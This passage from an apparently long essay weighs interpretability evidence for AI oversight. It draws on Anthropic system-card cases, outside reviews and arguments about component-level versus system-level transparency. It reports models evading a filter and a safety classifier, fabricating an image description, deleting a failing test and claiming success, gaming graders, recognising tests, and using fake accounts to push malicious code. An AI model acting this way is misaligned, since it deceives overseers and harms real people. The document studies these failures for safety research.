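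In another case, a list of active features could easily have misled readers. A safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed with the block, then wrote a script that left room for the setting and told the user to add it at launch. Features for evasion and secrecy were active even though the text mentioned neither. But the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model represented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked getting round a check but did not show that the model represented this as wrong. This is the difficulty Chalmers raised about concepts, since an active "secrecy" feature does not reveal what the system represents about secrecy.

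In all three cases, researchers examined the internals after they had a suspicious transcript. As with Pomerleau's vehicle at the bridge, this helped to explain a failure that had already occurred. The company acknowledges that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff. It had trouble making its automated behavioural tests imitate the long sessions on networked computers in which the incidents happened.

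Researchers also used features to search for problems during training. They sampled transcripts and flagged any in which a chosen feature reached the top 1% of its usual range. A Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and the researchers discarded groups in which the model was only, for example, reading about deception or writing fiction about it. People then read the most worrying of the remaining transcripts.

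In one training task, the model was supposed to delete some files, but a bug left it without a tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. A reviewer who saw only the result would probably have accepted the emptied files as a reasonable solution. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions in general.

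This kind of search produces many false alarms. If transcripts resemble the reference set, a top-1% threshold flags about one in a hundred for each feature, even when nothing is wrong. Separate monitoring of staff coding sessions found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts. At that rate, a single feature would raise more than 10,000 flags for every real cover-up.

Steering also showed that a feature's name can be a poor guide to its effect. Researchers cut off real transcripts just before a destructive action and had an earlier version of the model continue them. Amplifying features for peaceful or relaxed emotions made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less. Amplifying features for frustration, paranoia, caution or perfectionism made them less common.

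In one session, where the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials, both suppressing and amplifying a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" reduced the searching. Suppression made the model use ordinary methods instead, while amplification made it refuse the task as unsafe more often. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misbehaviour before stronger amplification led to refusals. Engineers therefore can't tell whether to amplify or suppress a feature just from knowing that it is associated with a bad action.

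For Mythos 5, researchers relied mostly on a newer verbaliser, part of a tool called a natural language autoencoder. The cases below come from Anthropic's June card. The last column shows what overseers would probably have concluded without the internal reading.

| What Mythos 5 did | What its text indicated | What the verbaliser described | Likely conclusion without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split a web address into pieces after a filter had blocked it | It was checking whether the network was reachable | A trick to get past the filter | The command was suspicious, but perhaps innocent |
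| Described an image that was missing from its input | No doubt about the image | Fabrication | The model had made an honest mistake |
| Ended an "exhaustive" search after one attempt | No relevant papers existed | Concern about running out of tokens, with 2.43 million left | The model was careless |
| Copied from a finished solution in a project's history | The choice was ordinary engineering | A justification that had to look like good engineering | The final report was clean, though the chain of thought revealed the copying |

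The readings could matter most in the second and third cases, where they suggest different fixes. Better image recognition would not help a model that describes images even though it internally represents them as missing. A model that stops early because its token count is wrong may need a clearer counter.

Overseers still need to check the readings against the model's visible behaviour. In one test, Mythos 5 calmly declined to consent to being retrained and said it would not sabotage anything, while the verbaliser produced phrases such as "weighing sabotage". Anthropic warns against treating those phrases as the model's real stance, because the conversation was about the model's autonomy and the verbaliser may have picked up that topic. The model's behaviour showed no serious resistance. Probe labels can be just as imprecise. The probe that flagged the copied solution was supposed to detect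 boredom.

### Models that recognise tests

A model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if it behaves well because it has recognised the test. Some models write openly that they suspect a test, as Mythos 5 did when it saw a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin and wrote in its chain of thought that this was "a classic agentic safety test". Overseers can count such remarks, but they also need to know how often a model represents a situation as a test without mentioning it.

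To find out how often Mythos Preview suspects a test, researchers removed scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation. They then applied the verbaliser to the marker that opens each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about what it is about to write, and graded the descriptions for signs of suspicion. Anthropic reports that the model "privately considers" the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite.

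That figure depends on whether one counts turns or branches of a conversation. Of the turns, 7.6% showed awareness of a test, mostly unspoken, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 83.0% showed none. The investigators could also rewind a conversation and take it in another direction, and 71.3% of the resulting branches showed no unspoken awareness. The remaining 28.7% seems to be the source of the 29%. The rate is higher for branches because a single turn that shows awareness is enough for the whole branch to be counted. If each turn had an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, a four-turn conversation would have a 27% chance of showing it at least once.

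The rate was far lower in real use. Across 465 internal coding sessions, the verbaliser detected signs of test awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns, and the model never mentioned a test in its text. Overseers who read only the text would have missed most of the model's test awareness during the test suite and taken more of its good behaviour at face value.

They would also have known less about whether this awareness mattered. In an earlier version of Mythos Preview, researchers suppressed three directions associated with tests, monitoring, and behaving differently when unobserved. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more often with people trying to misuse it. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the overall rate of misaligned behaviour remained below the rates of two older Claude models tested without suppression. The original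 tests had therefore made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was, but the experiment found no pattern of serious deception. The suppression may have been incomplete, however, because the researchers kept it weak enough to avoid garbled output.

Steering is probably the most useful contribution in either card. Testers can make a scenario more realistic, but that changes the model's input. Steering lets them try to make the model less suspicious that it is being tested while keeping the input the same, which gives a rough estimate of how much that suspicion affects the results.

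Anthropic used more measurements for Mythos 5. It applied probes and the verbaliser to 300 tokens from each transcript, and afterwards asked the model how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. Anthropic found high rates of awareness with all three methods but saw no sign of a dramatic increase over earlier models. Because the methods changed, these results cannot be compared directly with the 29%.

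Each measurement could distinguish tests from real sessions, and each gave higher scores to more suspicious scenarios, but the measurements correlated only weakly. They disagreed most about tests built from real coding sessions. The probes indicated that the model treated these much like real work, while the verbaliser and the follow-up question indicated considerably more test awareness. An overseer with only the probes would have concluded that the realistic tests had worked. Anthropic does not know whether the model has several kinds of test awareness or whether some of the measurements are faulty.

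The steering results for Mythos 5 were also less clear. Only the direction for behaving differently when unobserved both reduced the model's open remarks about tests and increased its misaligned behaviour. Unrelated control directions changed misaligned behaviour by comparable or smaller amounts, so some of the increase may have come simply from disturbing the model. The researchers also steered Mythos 5 at a tenth of the strength they had used on Mythos Preview, so it is hard to tell whether test awareness mattered less in the newer model.

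More realistic scenarios may not solve the problem either. One test asks a purchasing assistant to buy weapons-grade nuclear material, which would look suspicious however well it was staged. If a model would also suspect a test when it received a real request like this, its behaviour in the test may still be a fair guide to what it would do in real use. Anthropic can't check this because it has no comparable high-stakes transcripts from real use.

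### Models that write for the grader

Similarly, a model's output during training can reflect an expectation about how a grader will score it. Researchers looked for this in a different version of Mythos 5 by applying the verbaliser to 50 random tokens from each coding transcript. They found signs of grader awareness mostly in environments where another model judged the work and exploiting that judge could earn a higher reward. This awareness became more common as training went on. A monitor that read only the chain of thought flagged far fewer episodes.

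When Anthropic suppressed the directions for grader awareness, the model received less reward and was less likely to present minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed the user's instructions. Overseers who saw only the text could easily have mistaken these habits for conscientiousness. The effects were mostly on style, though, and Anthropic saw no severe increase in misaligned behaviour.

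### How much weight outside reviewers gave this evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that appears across many situations and has gone unnoticed. It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, how Anthropic trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. In the system cards, that assessment includes readings of internals alongside many behavioural tests. The company lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than it believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, points out that the company's overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had risen from "very low" to "low" since the previous edition.

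METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed several of these arguments. In March, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to carry out sabotage. METR found the evidence generally clear but thought more analysis would have improved parts of it.

The October review was harsher. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also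 led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

On this view, evidence from the models' internals did little to establish that they were safe. If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, people can be reassured without knowing what its features mean, but that reassurance weakens as models become more capable. The review also has limits, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing.

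METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more non-public data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for models as of mid-July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. The limits on capability that reassured METR in October may therefore not last long.

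A government test of Mythos 5 showed what Anthropic's own assessment had left uncertain. In June, Anthropic was "fairly confident" that it could test the model for major alignment problems. The UK AI Security Institute then gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

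The June card had already warned of reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals, but it took outside testers to show how far the model could go. XenoSpectrum adds that the company and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because they were better trained or because they were better at recognising tests. Good behaviour in the test is consistent with either explanation.

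Reviewers also lack an agreed standard for judging this kind of evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) observes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She adds that when companies report good scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to know whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

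### Why it is harder to prove that a feature is absent

If an overseer finds a concealment feature active while a model is covering something up, and shows by steering that the feature affects what the model does, the overseer has learned something even if nobody understands thousands of the model's other features. Showing that a model has no tendency to deceive is much harder, because the overseer has to know that the tools would have found such a tendency if it existed.

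One such miss involved Mythos Preview, which was told in a training task to fix five failing tests without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of the tokens, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for one. Someone using only the autoencoder could have wrongly reported that the model did not represent a grader. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. The company also tried and failed to measure grader awareness in Mythos 5 with sparse autoencoders.

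Testers can also miss a feature if it lies in a layer that the autoencoder does not cover, or if it becomes active only in situations they never tried. A probe for deception must be trained on examples of deception, and researchers mostly have staged examples, which may differ from real deception.

The value of a clean result therefore depends on how often the method finds a problem when one exists, and nobody knows that rate for frontier models. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is secretly deceptive and runs a method that never raises false alarms. If the method detects 80% of deceptive models, a clean result reduces the probability to about 1%. If it detects 20%, the probability falls only to about 4%.

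Researchers can estimate a detection rate for problems they plant themselves. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. This is good evidence that access to a model's internals can help, but the successful teams could also search the training data, and a planted aim may be easier to find than one that emerged by accident.

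### What to expect from interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set an ambitious goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Soon afterwards, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that the tools leave too much of a model unexplained for anyone to be confident that nothing is hidden there, and that a sufficiently capable model might learn to evade them.

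Nanda does not think that testing behaviour would be reliable enough either. He recommends several imperfect layers of defence, including interpretability. If three layers each missed 20% of dangerous cases independently, together they would miss 0.8%. But the layers may share a weakness. A model that recognises when it is being tested could defeat several behavioural checks at once, which is a good reason to include a method that does not depend entirely on behaviour.

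His team at Google DeepMind has changed its work to match. In early 2025 it reported that probes built on sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary probes at spotting harmful intent in users' requests, particularly on unfamiliar data. It then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Later that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team proposed that researchers start from a problem that matters for safety, choose a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest method first. It argued that without such a task, researchers can easily mistake an appealing explanation for a useful one. Suppressing test awareness fits this approach well because it improves a safety test without requiring researchers to understand the whole model.

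Other researchers still hope to reverse-engineer networks completely. Leo Gao of OpenAI gives two main reasons in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The first is that researchers who understand a mechanism can distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, such as a model being honest and a model only pretending to be. The second is that general knowledge of how networks work is more likely to apply to future models than a technique tuned to present ones.

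Gao and colleagues have made some progress by training small language models in which most weights are zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. They could trace small circuits in these models for simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in a computer program. But the models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and closing a quotation is much simpler than planning a cover-up. Even if we understood one model completely, we would still not know how it behaves in a system with other agents.

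The evidence from the system cards favours the pragmatic approach for now. Partial readings helped overseers interpret a suspicious deletion, find odd training episodes and estimate the effect of test awareness, and none of this required explaining the whole model. But the conflicting measurements of test awareness in Mythos 5 support Gao's case for going further, because the researchers could not tell which measurement, if any, was right without knowing the mechanism.

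## The case for making every component interpretable

On the strictest view of scope, nobody should rely on a system until people can interpret every component. For the arrival system, somebody would have to be able to explain the arrival-time predictor, the sequence planner and the language model as fully as a programmer can explain the separation checker. (Lipton's decomposability is stricter still, because it requires a meaning for every number inside a model.) Four arguments support the requirement, all concerning faults that stay hidden inside a component.

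### Finding the component that failed

When the arrival system proposes a bad landing order, engineers have to decide what to repair. The planner may have made the mistake, or it may have worked correctly from a bad estimate. According to this argument, they can't tell which happened unless the planner can be examined.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much the available information matters when a language model diagnoses a failure. They collected 220 failed runs from three language-model systems for answering questions, carrying out web tasks or repairing software. Experts labelled each run with the component responsible and the step at which failure became inevitable, and a language model then tried to identify both.

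| What the model had | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Each component's outputs | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs, inputs and the system's configuration | 66% | 30% |
| All of these, and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

More information clearly helped. It consisted of instructions, messages, tool logs and a description of how the parts fit together, and none of it came from inside a language model. The experiment therefore supports recording everything that passes between components, but gives no direct evidence about interpreting the components themselves. Even the experts sometimes disagreed. Their first independent labels scored 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

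Finding the responsible component also depends on knowing what each one was supposed to do. If one agent invents a fact and a later fact-checking agent misses it, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact-checker, because the system could still have recovered until then. By the same rule, if the planner proposes an unsafe order and the separation checker passes it, the decisive failure is the separation checker's. An engineer can conclude this without understanding the planner, although understanding it might help to stop the unsafe proposals.

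Newer models find faults better but still miss many. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested several on an older collection of failed runs that records only outputs. In short runs, averaging nine steps, GPT-5.6 Terra did best, identifying the exact step 52% of the time. In long runs, averaging 29 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the same measure, at 39%, while Opus 5 named the right component 82% of the time. The percentages for long runs are consistent with a test of only 28 runs, so small differences between models mean little. Some misses were probably unavoidable, since Chen and colleagues judged that the cause of at least 21% of the failures in that collection can't be reliably identified from outputs alone.

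Zheng and colleagues also found internals useful, but they used those of the model diagnosing the failure, not those of the component that had failed. When they prompted a small model, Qwen 7B, it picked the right step in 11% to 14% of the short runs. A probe reading the same model's activations picked it in 48%. They conclude that the model encodes the answer without stating it. But only the probe was trained on labelled failures, which may explain some of the gap.

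### Hidden faults in reused and switchable parts

General systems save effort by reusing learned skills. According to Bieger and Thórisson, one advantage of hierarchical reinforcement learning is that a system can learn a subtask once and use it wherever it comes up. A hidden fault in the learned skill then also appears wherever the system uses it.

Suppose the arrival-time predictor has learned to expect early arrivals from one airline, whose aircraft are faster. This shortcut does little harm while the predictor only helps to arrange the landing order. Later, engineers reuse the predictor to detect conflicts between flight paths, and the airline leases some slower aircraft. At 240 knots, a one-minute error in timing is a four-nautical-mile error in position, which could hide a dangerous conflict. Engineers would not have seen this risk in the predictor's good record, because that record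 came from arranging landings.

Engineers could retest the predictor before giving it the new job, but without an explanation they might not think to test that airline with different aircraft.

Testing is harder if controllers can turn learned subtasks on and off separately. With ten subtasks, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different systems, and no airport can run a year of trials on each. Engineers who know what every subtask does, and how the subtasks affect one another, can work out what to expect from a combination that nobody has tried. They can apply the same knowledge to all 1,024 combinations, whereas a trial of one combination is only indirect evidence about another.

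The controller at the switches needs less than this. She has to know that a subtask sets approach speeds, when it sets them badly, and which other subtasks depend on it, but not how its weights produce a speed. This knowledge is close to what Bieger and Thórisson call traceability.

### One unexamined part

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, warn that opacity in any process within or between agents can compromise the safety of the whole system. A simple calculation shows why. If a system fails whenever any of its *n* components fails, then

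P(the system fails) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

where *p*ᵢ is the chance that component *i* fails. Suppose engineers have shown that nine of ten components each fail less than once in a million uses. If they know nothing about the tenth, they have no useful bound on the system, however much work they put into the other nine.

The argument is sound for systems in which every component has to work. It is weaker where one component can contain another's failures. For example, a separation checker that uses radar can contain most of the planner's failures. The calculation also requires a failure rate, which good tests may provide without explaining how the component works. So the argument shows that engineers need some evidence about every component that can cause harm, and interpretability is one way to get it.

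### Explaining the parts and how they combine

All four arguments assume that explanations of components add up to something useful about the system. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, give a test for when they do. They draw a model as a graph, in which points stand for operations and lines show where the results go. An annotation consists of:

- a subgraph, which is the piece of the model to explain
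- a hypothesis about what that piece does, in terms the audience understands
- evidence that the hypothesis is true of the model, such as a derivation or an experiment that removes the piece

A leaf annotation explains a single piece, and a composition annotation explains how pieces combine. A model passes if valid leaf annotations cover every point in the graph, valid composition annotations cover every combination, and the annotations build up to a single annotation that runs from the model's inputs to its outputs.

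The second kind of annotation is needed because the first doesn't explain how the pieces of a model combine. Suppose one piece of a medical model computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure. A doctor who understands both still doesn't know whether the model adds the two risks, multiplies them, or gives high blood pressure more weight in older patients.

Merry and colleagues apply the test to PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. It has 12 predictors, such as age, smoking and diabetes, and three interaction terms. Their explanation has 12 leaf annotations, four more that combine predictors into groups such as demographics, and one for the whole model. According to the leaf annotation for age, each extra year raises the risk by about 7% to 8%. According to the top annotation, effects add up on a logarithmic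 scale, so they multiply on the ordinary scale. A reader needs both annotations to work out that ten extra years roughly double the risk.

Some models that people usually call interpretable also fail the test. Each leaf of a regression with 10,000 inputs is easy to annotate, since each input contributes a fixed amount per unit. But annotating the combination as the sum of all 10,000 contributions explains nothing useful. Unless the inputs fall into meaningful groups, nobody can understand the model as a whole.

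The argument against dense neural networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, is less convincing. Merry and colleagues calculate that a network with 336 connections, about the size of the one that warned about aircraft, has 2³³⁶ possible subgraphs, or more than 10¹⁰¹, and infer that finding the meaningful ones is intractable. But a search can be easy even when there are many possibilities. A computer can sort 20 aircraft by distance almost instantly, although there are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to order them. The count shows only that nobody can find the meaningful subgraphs by trying every one.

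Merry and colleagues present their test as sufficient but not necessary. A model that passes is explainable, but one that fails may be explainable in another way. A regulator who required models to pass the test for approval would be treating it as necessary, and could reject models that are explainable.

### When faithful parts give a faithful whole

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, address what an explanation of a part must contain. They separate a model's wiring from what each box in the wiring computes. An explanation of a box is faithful if someone could use it to rebuild the box's behaviour to within a chosen tolerance:

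*d*(what the box computes, what the rebuilt box computes) ≤ *ε*

Here *d* measures the difference between the two, and *ε* is the tolerance. The description "This box is a mathematical function" is true of every box but fails the condition, because nobody could rebuild anything from it.

If every explanation is exact, someone can rebuild each box, connect the copies in the original way, and get a system that behaves like the original. If the explanations are allowed some error, small errors can grow from box to box. Suppose ten boxes stand in a row, each doubles any difference in its input, and each explanation is off by up to *ε*. The error can reach *ε* after the first box, 2*ε* + *ε* = 3*ε* after the second, 7*ε* after the third, and 1,023*ε* after the tenth, so explanations that are accurate enough for each box can be useless for the whole system.

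Gauderis and colleagues also allow people to redraw the boundaries between components. In their example, a model names an animal and its colour, and its original wiring appears to mix the two tasks. A different diagram of the same computation separates them, which makes each half easy to describe. Requiring every component to be interpretable may therefore be a problem if the components are the ones engineers defined, because the system may be easier to understand when divided differently. For example, one learned function might be spread across the predictor and the planner, and explaining each separately would then be harder than explaining both together.

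Redrawing the diagram with smaller boxes makes each box simpler but adds connections between them, and if the diagram becomes too large, nobody can work through it. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that interpretations are partial in practice. Their result describes what would follow if we had faithful explanations of every part, but it doesn't establish whether anyone can find such explanations for a large model.

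### Two controllers that are safe alone

A system can surprise people who understand each of its parts. Suppose the arrival system has two short, readable programs that correct the spacing between aircraft. Each reads the error *e*, the actual gap minus the intended gap, and orders a speed change that shifts the gap by −1.2*e* before the next reading.

With only one controller switched on, the error after one round is

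*e* − 1.2*e* = −0.2*e*

An error of 1 mile becomes −0.2 miles, then 0.04, then −0.008, so the controller overshoots a little and settles. An engineer who read the program, or tested it for a year, would be right to approve it, and the other controller is the same.

With both switched on, each reads the same error and each orders the full correction:

*e* − 1.2*e* − 1.2*e* = −1.4*e*

Now an error of 1 mile becomes −1.4 miles, then 1.96, then −2.74, so two controllers that are each safe alone are dangerous together. After ten rounds the error would be about 29 miles, if aircraft could change speed that much.

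Anyone who knows the two gains and the wiring can predict the system's behaviour. When controllers act on the same reading, their gains add up to a total *G*, and each round multiplies the error by 1 − *G*. The error shrinks only if this factor is between −1 and 1, so *G* has to be between 0 and 2. One controller's gain of 1.2 is in that range, but two controllers total 2.4, so the error grows. If the same controllers took turns instead, each acting on a fresh reading, two rounds would reduce an error *e* to (−0.2) × (−0.2)*e* = 0.04*e*, and the spacing would settle.

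The engineers had two good leaf annotations but no composition annotation. The kind of leaf annotation also mattered. "This controller settles the spacing" is true only when the controller works alone, whereas "this controller shifts the gap by −1.2*e*" is true in any arrangement, and someone can use it to rebuild the controller and calculate what a pair will do. Requiring each component to be interpretable would not have prevented the failure, because both programs fully met that requirement. Testing both together would have exposed the problem within a few rounds, without any explanation.

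### When nobody can work through the combination

One line of arithmetic supplies the missing explanation for the two controllers, but for a neural network we may be unable to find one. Each weight and operation in a language model is already as readable as the five-mile rule. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every weight in a network and understand each operation, but still do not understand the network.

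Combining parts can make a system hard to explain even when there are very few of them. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines how hard it is for a computer to find certain explanations of predictions made by ensembles, which are groups of models that vote. One such explanation is a set of inputs that guarantees the result whatever the other inputs are. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed set does this for a single linear model, but for an ensemble of just two linear models, no method is fast in every case unless P = NP. That would mean computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, which most computer scientists believe is false.

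Suppose the ensemble gives a warning only if both models do, and an engineer wants to know whether the fixed inputs rule a warning out. With one model, she sets each free input to the value that most favours a warning and checks the score. With two, an input that raises one score may lower the other. For example, one model might warn only if the selected numbers from a list add up to at least 100, and the other only if they add up to at most 100. She then has to find out whether any selection adds up to exactly 100, which is a well-known hard problem when the list is long.

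Small groups of decision trees are much easier. If two trees have 100 endings each, a computer can check all 10,000 pairs. With 100 such trees, there would be 10²⁰⁰ combinations. Bassan and colleagues prove that the general problem is hard even if each tree is tiny.

These are worst-case results about computing particular explanations. A combination of two linear models with five inputs each is still easy to explain, and an engineer may accept a rougher explanation than the ones in the proofs. But the results show that a system can be hard to interpret even when each of its parts is easy to interpret, and that the number and type of parts matter as well as their simplicity.

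### Agents with tools and memory

The wiring of the two controllers is fixed, but in many current systems language models decide during a run which tool to use, what to store in memory and which other agent to call. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025) observes that explaining such a system requires tracing which agent did what and how the agents' work combined, and that methods designed for single models do not directly do this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise hold that only systems behave, though models may think.

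They give several reasons why an explanation of the model may miss the behaviour. A system may generate many answers and choose one with a separate procedure. Several agents may together produce effects that nobody would find by studying one of them, as with birds in a flock. Or a feature inside the model may only point to a process elsewhere. In the arrival system, activity that stands for "today's directive" might only trigger a search of the memory. Someone could understand that activity perfectly and still not know that the memory holds yesterday's directive.

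Zhu and colleagues describe further cases in which good explanations of each component fail to explain the system:

- **Delayed errors.** An agent misreads its surroundings at one step. This narrows its reasoning two steps later, affects its choice of tool after four, and causes a visible failure after seven. A correct explanation of the seventh step does not mention the cause.
- **Explanations that do not fit together.** A heat map for the camera, attention weights for the language model and a log for the tools are in different units, so nobody can compare them to decide which component was at fault.
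- **Overlapping runs.** A system that serves many users at once can produce thousands of component-level explanations for one failure, and engineers may be unable to tell a bad decision from a shortage of computing power.
- **Memory.** Current tools do not show which memories an agent wrote, retrieved or ignored.

They also explain why SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for a prediction among its inputs, works badly on components. SHAP evaluates the outcome for every possible subset of the inputs. If a system needs perception, planning and execution to do anything, almost every subset fails. SHAP then gives each of the three components a third of the credit for a success and assigns none of them any blame for a failure.

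These cases are constructed, and the paper does not measure how common they are. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent attempt 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking a flight. Another model, which was not given the outcomes, checked the log of each run for six kinds of error. Failed and successful runs differed most clearly in state-tracking errors, in which the agent lost track of the current facts, for example by relying on an outdated booking. These errors occurred in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The agent succeeded in 38% of the runs with such an error and 74% of those without.

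Chaduvula and colleagues describe these as slow failures, in which early steps look reasonable and inconsistencies build up. In a set of web tasks they found fast failures, in which the agent could no longer succeed after one wrong choice of tool. They could use SHAP to rank the marked errors by average importance, but they needed the log to see what had gone wrong in a particular run. With 50 airline runs and six kinds of error, the difference in state tracking could be partly luck. The web tasks had only two successes to compare with the failures. The results are better evidence that logs are useful than that any one error is the main cause of failure.

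Zhu and colleagues conclude that a system's behaviour cannot be reduced to the sum of the explanations of its components. They are right that explaining each component separately is not enough, as the two controllers show, but explaining the components together with their connections could still be enough. In practice, some connections don't exist until the system runs, so engineers can't annotate them all in advance. They can record the connections and explain the run afterwards, or limit which connections the system can make.

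*Conversable Complexity* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that groups of language-model agents can be interpreted because people can question each agent, profile its behaviour and probe its internals. People could understand older simulations, such as models of flocks, because each member followed simple rules. Language-model agents are complex, but they can answer questions. The paper doubts whether their answers are trustworthy and recommends combining several kinds of evidence. That caution is necessary because Claude, when asked how it had added two numbers, fluently described carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used.

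### What the requirement would exclude

Taken literally, the requirement that every component be interpretable would rule out every system that contains a large language model, because nobody can yet fully explain one. It would also rule out most systems that use deep networks to recognise speech or images. The two designs that Bieger and Thórisson favoured, NARS and AERA, are not widely used, and the simple models that Rudin recommends could not replace the language model.

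Waiting for better explanations would also take a lot of work. Merry and colleagues concede that annotations take a great deal of time to write and check. Suppose one annotation could cover 1,000 weights and took ten minutes to write and check. A small language model with seven billion weights would need seven million annotations, or about 580 years of one person's working time, before anyone began on the combinations. If the model kept learning, some of the annotations would soon be out of date.

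AI could reduce this effort. Merry and colleagues used generative AI to draft their explanation of PREDICT and then checked it by hand. Two or three people can do this checking for a model with 12 predictors, but other AI systems would have to do most of it for millions of annotations. Under the strict requirement, people would have to be able to interpret those systems too.

A requirement can be right even when meeting it means giving up a lot. Where a failure could kill hundreds of people, an airport might reasonably do without a component that nobody can explain. The argument from switches is a good reason for it to prefer parts whose behaviour it can calculate. But the requirement would not have stopped the two controllers, and much of the information that helped engineers find failures came from the connections between components. The engineer Eric Drexler argues instead that people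 can oversee a system through its structure while its components remain opaque. For the arrival system, the strict requirement would mean removing the language model and having controllers enter each day's directives by hand.

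## The case for transparency of the system with opaque components

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) expects learned procedures to stay opaque and thinks it would be unwise to plan on anything better. He argues that people can still understand and control a system built from such procedures. He predicts that general AI will arrive as a large collection of services. Each performs a bounded task with bounded time and resources, and one of them develops new services. Overseers can decide what goes into each service, record what comes out, and watch which other services it calls on.

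In an earlier talk with the same title, Drexler (2018) gave the example of a translation program. It may need knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives to translate well, but it only turns one string of characters into another. For the arrival system, his claim means that an airport can govern the predictor, the planner and the language model even if nobody ever explains their weights.

### What a component cannot know

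Information that a component never receives, in training or in use, will also be absent from its outputs. Drexler accepts that inference blurs this limit, but only to a degree, since nothing could infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics without knowledge of language. If the arrival-time predictor has only ever received positions, speeds, winds and aircraft types, it can't delay a flight because of who is on board.

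If engineers withhold information carelessly, an AI system can still infer it. Suppose they remove airline names from the predictor's inputs so that it stops expecting early arrivals from one airline. This would probably fail, because a flight's origin, aircraft type and time of day usually identify the airline.

Drexler adds that limits at a boundary carry through to everything behind it, because a component cannot pass on information that it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages. Information theory has a theorem of this kind, the data-processing inequality. Let *S* be the day's directives, *X* the message that the language model sends to the planner, and *Y* anything that the planner and the components behind it then do. If *S* can affect *Y* only through *X*, then

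*I*(*S*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *X*)

where *I*(*A*; *B*) is the number of bits of information that *B* gives about *A*. If the language model may send only one of 16 preset configurations each morning, the message carries at most four bits. Nothing behind the boundary can then depend on more than four bits of the directives. A free-text message of 500 characters could carry more than 3,000 bits. The airport gets this guarantee without understanding either network, but loses it if there is another route, such as a shared memory.

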